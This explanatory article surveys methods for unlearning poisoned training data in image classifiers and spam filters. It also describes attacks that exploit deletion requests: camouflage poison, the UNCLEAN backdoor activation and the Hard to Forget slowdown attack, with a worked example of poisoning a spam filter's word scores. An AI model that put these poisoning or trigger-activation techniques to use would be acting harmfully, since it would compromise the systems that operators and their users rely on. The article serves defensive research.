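Retraining from scratch removes poison reliably only if the operator has found all of it. Suppose an image classifier has learned from 50,000 samples, and an attacker gave 500 of them a backdoor trigger and a false label. The operator finds 400 of the poisoned samples, deletes them, and retrains from scratch on the other 49,600. Those still include 100 poisoned samples, about 0.2%, which may be enough to teach the new model the same backdoor.

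In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for undoing the harm of manipulated data when the operator has identified only part of it. They assume that the identified part is a random sample of the manipulated data, as it would be if the operator had closely inspected a random portion of the training data. They measure success by how often the model gives the correct label for inputs the attack affects, such as images with the trigger, and by its accuracy on all other inputs.

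### Retraining on what is left

Goel and colleagues tried two manipulations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one, they planted a backdoor triggered by a small white patch. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated samples.

With 500 backdoored images, 1% of the data, retraining without the identified ones brought no improvement when the operator had found fewer than 80% of them, and even at 80% it did not remove the backdoor. The pattern was similar when the attacker had poisoned only 100 images, as many as the operator missed at 80%. Methods that continue training on the retain set also failed, because that set still contained the poisoned images the operator had missed. Against the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the operator found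 more of them.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain this difference by how much the corrupted samples resemble one another. A few missed images with the same trigger are enough to teach the model a rule that it applies to any image with that trigger. A missed image with a random wrong label teaches the model little beyond that one image. Images of cats and dogs with their labels swapped fall in between.

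Goel and colleagues caution that using the 400 known samples to find the other 100 may be impossible when the known set is small and the attacker has hidden the poison well. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and 500 examples are few for learning a subtle pattern among that many numbers.

### Weakening the parameters that carry the trigger

One method in their tests removed the backdoor when the operator knew only 50 of the 500 images. Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, does no further training, so the missed poison has no chance to restore the trigger. It works like this:

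1. For each parameter w, it calculates an importance I on all the training data and an importance I_f on the forget set. The importance is roughly the average squared gradient, which shows how strongly the model's loss depends on that parameter.
2. If I_f is no more than α times I, it leaves the parameter alone.
3. Otherwise it shrinks the parameter:

w ← w × min(λ·I / I_f, 1)

The method shrinks a parameter only if its importance on the known poison is more than α times its importance on all the data, and λ sets how strongly the parameter shrinks. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A parameter of 2.0 has an importance of 0.01 on all the data and 0.5 on the known poison, a ratio of 50, so it shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, 0.04. Another parameter has importances of 0.3 and 0.4, a ratio of about 1.3, so it stays the same. The missed poison hardly affects the calculation because I, the importance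 on all the data, is an average over 50,000 samples.

SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It brought no improvement against the swapped labels. To find out why, Goel and colleagues looked at the importance ratios. A few parameters stood out in the backdoored model, with ratios as high as 800, while no ratio reached 200 in the model that confused two classes. The confusion was probably spread over many parameters that the model also needs for other things.

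The number of possible labels matters too. On medical scans with only two labels, SCRUB did well even when the operator had found few of the poisoned samples, because a model that moves away from the wrong label can only move toward the right one. A filter that sorts mail into spam and harmless would have the same advantage.

### Stopping before the damage

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) designed *Potion* to reduce SSD's damage to ordinary accuracy. They suspected that SSD often weakens the wrong parameters because its importance estimates are noisy. If a parameter's estimated importance for all the data happens to be close to zero, the ratio becomes huge even if the parameter has nothing to do with the trigger. Potion therefore measures importance by how much the length of the model's output vector changes with each parameter. An earlier variant used the squared length, which produces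 more extreme values.

Potion also has a rule for deciding how many parameters to weaken:

1. It starts with a small number of parameters, those with the highest ratios.
2. It weakens them and checks how often the model still gives the attacker's labels on the known poisoned samples.
3. If this share is still above 20% of its original value, it returns to the original model and tries again with a larger selection.
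4. It stops as soon as the share falls below that limit.

The limit is 20% rather than zero because some poisoned images may really belong to the attacker's class. In CIFAR-10, about one in ten would. The model should keep the same label for those images, and forcing it to change the label would damage it.

Tuning by accuracy on the retain set would be misleading. Suppose the attacker poisoned 1,000 images and the operator found 100. The other 900 are still in the retain set, about 810 of them with false labels. A perfectly repaired model would not predict those labels, so its measured accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points. The operator could mistake this for damage and stop too early.

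The table gives averages over both CIFAR datasets and several amounts of poison. "Repaired" means accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of what a model trained without poison achieves.

| Method | Repaired, 10% to 100% of poison known | Change in ordinary accuracy | Repaired, one sample known | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |
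| Retraining on the retain set | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |

Potion repaired more of the damage than SSD did and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68 points to 1.41. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, it took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining. It also worked well when only one poisoned sample was known, though the results varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

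Potion still relies on the trigger being concentrated in a few parameters. In the 2025 tests of REM, Potion failed badly on random wrong labels, which have no common pattern and so no common location in the network. REM instead adds new neurons to the network and cleans the old ones with a method that uses only the forget set. It then trains on the retain set in a way that steers the missed corruption into the new neurons, and switches those neurons off. According to Schoepf and colleagues, REM was the only method that did well with random labels, swapped classes and triggers alike, whether the operator knew 10% of the corrupted data or all of it.

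### Repair without the old data

SSD, Potion and REM all use the original training data, which many continually learning models discard. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes CUTS, a method for an operator who has only the poisoned model and a good idea of the attack. The operator collects some new images, adds the suspected trigger, gives them the attacker's label and briefly trains the model on them, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the parameters approximates the direction in which the poison pushed the model, so the operator subtracts a multiple of that change from the original poisoned model. The operator chooses the smallest multiple at which the trigger works on no more than 1% of the collected images.

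Suppose a model's two parameters would be (5, 0) without poison and are (5.5, 3) with it. Further training on the operator's poisoned images moves them to (5.6, 3.6), a change of (0.1, 0.6). Subtracting five times this change from the poisoned model's parameters restores (5, 0). Real networks are less linear than this, but CUTS nearly eliminated backdoors in tests, with little loss of accuracy. However, the operator must know what the trigger looks like, so the method is available to someone who has found a few poisoned images with a visible patch but not to someone with only a vague suspicion.

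RELOAD, a method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses a saved gradient instead of the poisoned samples. The total gradient over all the data is the sum of the gradients over the forget set and the retain set, so an operator who saved the total at the end of training can subtract the retain set's gradient to get the forget set's. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent using the forget set's gradient, resets the parameters most closely tied to the forget set, and trains on the retain set.

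With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, RELOAD achieved high accuracy on the affected images even when the operator had identified only ten. Its last step trains on the other 90, and it is unclear why this does not bring the backdoor back. The saved gradient is specific to one set of parameters, so the operator of a model that keeps learning would have to save a new one after every update.

### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

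An operator may notice an attack before he has identified any poisoned training data, for example when a door-entry system admits a stranger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one such wrong answer and work back to the training samples responsible. Their method, Delta-Influence, builds on influence scores, which use gradients to estimate how much each training sample contributed to a given answer. Used directly, these scores often miss the poison. The method instead looks at how the scores change:

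1. The operator calculates the influence of every training sample on the wrong answer.
2. He alters the test image, for instance by blurring or rotating it, and pairs it with a random label. This breaks its link with the poison.
3. He recalculates the scores, and repeats this for many different alterations.
4. He flags every training sample whose score drops sharply in nearly all the repetitions.
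5. He removes the flagged samples and retrains, or uses another unlearning method.

Suppose one training image has an influence of 8, which falls to 1, 0 and 2 under three separate alterations. Another has an influence of 5, which changes to 6, 1 and 4. If a drop of more than 3 counts as sharp, the first image's influence drops sharply every time and the second's only once, so the operator flags the first image.

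Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a visible patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, and a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew. Retraining without the flagged samples reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. The next best methods did so in three.

These results also show that the share of poison found can be a poor guide to whether removing it will end the attack. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 97 of the 500 Witches' Brew images, yet removing those ended the attack. When the researchers removed the other 403 instead, the attack still worked every time. But with the faint pattern, the operator had to find nearly all the poisoned images.

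Delta-Influence needs the training data and at least one answer that the operator knows the attacker caused. Starting instead from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. It worked against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100 but left the attack fully effective on CIFAR-10.

Most of the samples it flags are also honest. These figures for CIFAR-10 follow from the detection rates that the researchers report:

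| Attack | Poisoned images flagged, out of 500 | Honest images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | 500 | about 3,300 |
| Witches' Brew | 97 | about 2,800 |
| Visible patch | 496 | about 2,300 |

Starting from several wrong answers gives better results than starting from one. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, when the operator started from one wrong answer, 49% of the images flagged for the patch attack were poisoned, compared with 67% when the operator started from five.

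### Honest data in the forget set

Losing thousands of clean images did surprisingly little harm in these tests. The CIFAR-10 model was 91.0% accurate after retraining without the images flagged for Witches' Brew, compared with 92.2% when the researchers removed only poisoned images. Losing the roughly 2,800 clean images therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. However, at least 2,000 images of every class remained, so the model could still learn each class.

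Honest data from real drift may have no such substitutes. Suppose the supermarket's delivery messages make up 3% of a user's mail, and the operator mistakes all the reports about them for poison. After he retrains without those reports, the filter sends every delivery message to junk again. Overall accuracy falls by only three points, but the filter has lost everything it learned about the change.

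The choice of unlearning method matters even more if the operator flags only some of the honest reports. If he mistakenly puts 50 of 500 in the forget set, a filter retrained on the other 450 still learns the new meaning of the phrase. SSD and Potion are useful against poison because they also remove the influence of poisoned samples the operator did not find. Here, they would probably weaken the parameters that hold what the filter learned from all 500 honest reports.

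Potion's stopping rule would make this worse, because Potion continues until the model predicts no more than 20% of the labels in the forget set, and the labels of honest samples are correct. If half the set is honest and the model originally predicted every label in it, Potion can't reach that limit without making the model misclassify at least 60% of the honest half. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in SSD and SCRUB, which lost much more accuracy than retraining when the forget set contained many honest images. Retraining, or further training on the retain set, is therefore safer for an operator who suspects that the forget set contains honest samples, provided that it also includes enough of the poison.

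Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy a model loses when the wrongly deleted data come from real drift. Goel and colleagues mention wrongly flagged clean samples as a complication for later work, and the figures from Delta-Influence concern ordinary images from an unchanging dataset. A simple, direct test would be to train a model through a known change in the data, put some of the legitimate new data in the forget set along with real poison, and measure accuracy on the new data separately. Until then, operators can run the same check on their own models with recent examples they have verified. They should also quarantine flagged samples rather than delete them.

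### Deletion requests as attacks

Outsiders can also choose what goes into the forget set. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased, and regulators have sometimes extended this right to models trained on the data. An attacker can contribute data and later ask the operator to remove some of it.

*Hidden Poison* describes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker adds poison samples and camouflage samples that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks for the camouflage to be removed, and the poison takes effect. *Hidden Poison* demonstrates this on image classifiers, with correctly labelled samples designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

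The same idea would work on SpamBayes. Suppose the training set holds equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. A spammer invents a brand name for next month's campaign and uses it in 60 messages. His accounts report 30 of them as spam and 30 as harmless, so the name gets a neutral score of 0.5. He then asks the operator to delete the 30 spam reports. After retraining, the score is 0.02, and the name makes a message look legitimate. Better unlearning would not help, because retraining has already removed exactly the reports the spammer wanted deleted.

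In the UNCLEAN attack, described in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), the deleted data are genuine. The attacker first adds an almost invisible pattern to images of the target class, say ships, and of another class, say dogs, keeping all the labels correct. Because the pattern appears with both classes, the model links it only weakly to either. The attacker then requests the deletion of unaltered dog pictures. As the model unlearns the dogs, it also loses the link between the pattern and dogs, but it keeps the link with ships.

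On CIFAR-10, the pattern made the model give the attacker's answer 28% of the time before the deletion and between 78% and 93% of the time afterwards, depending on which of five approximate unlearning methods the operator used. With the most vulnerable method, accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 70.8% to 70.2%, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. Neural Cleanse, the backdoor scanner, never identified the true target class. A defence called I-BAU, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in general, did better, but the attack still worked 59% of the time.

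In the tests, the attacker poisoned about 5% of the training data, which would be hard to do in a large collection. The models were also weak to begin with. The tests did not include retraining from scratch, so it is unclear whether exact deletion would also activate the backdoor.

A third attack aims to slow down deletion. Some unlearning methods for simple models are mathematically guaranteed to produce a result almost indistinguishable from retraining. They make a quick approximate correction for each deletion and keep a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a limit, they retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, designed training samples whose removal adds as much as possible to that bound.

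If the limit is 1 and an ordinary deletion adds 0.0075 toward it, the operator can make 133 quick corrections before he has to retrain. If each of the attacker's samples adds 0.12, the operator can make only eight. Marchant and colleagues measured a similar drop, from 132 quick corrections between retrainings to about eight, for a model that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights. At those rates, the average deletion would take about 13 times as much computation. On four datasets, the number of quick corrections fell by 67% to 94%, with almost no effect on the model's accuracy. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data of his own to design the samples with.

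Rejecting samples with a large influence on the model would stop some of this, but Marchant and colleagues point out that some honest samples naturally have a large influence too, and the first examples of a real change are likely to be among them. Making the model less sensitive to individual samples also helps, but makes it somewhat less accurate.

### Checking a deletion before release

A deletion changes the model's parameters, so the operator should treat it as an update and put it through quarantine like any other. Checking the content of the request is not enough, since UNCLEAN asks for the removal of genuine, unaltered images. These attacks suggest other checks:

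1. The operator verifies who is asking and looks for linked accounts. He then examines what the same source would leave behind. In both the camouflage attack and UNCLEAN, the danger lies in the samples that the attacker does not ask to delete.
2. He carries out the deletion on a copy of the model and tests it like any quarantined update, with recent examples of real changes in the reference data. He also checks the copy for unusual sensitivity to small changes in the input, which might reveal a backdoor.
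3. He processes requests in batches and limits how often any one source can trigger a full retraining. If an attacker submitted 500 requests one at a time, at eight quick corrections per retraining, he could force about 55 retrainings. A single batch would need at most one.

An operator has less time to quarantine a deletion request than new data, because the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". Newatia and colleagues note that it allows organisations to keep the data temporarily while they unlearn it. With a method like RELOAD, the operator could delete the stored data immediately and hold back only the new version of the model. But the operator can't hold it back indefinitely, because the old version still reflects data that someone has asked to have removed.

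If the copy fails the tests, he can roll back to before the source's first contribution and replay the later training without that source's data. This satisfies the request and removes both the camouflage and the poison, but it also removes any honest data from the source.
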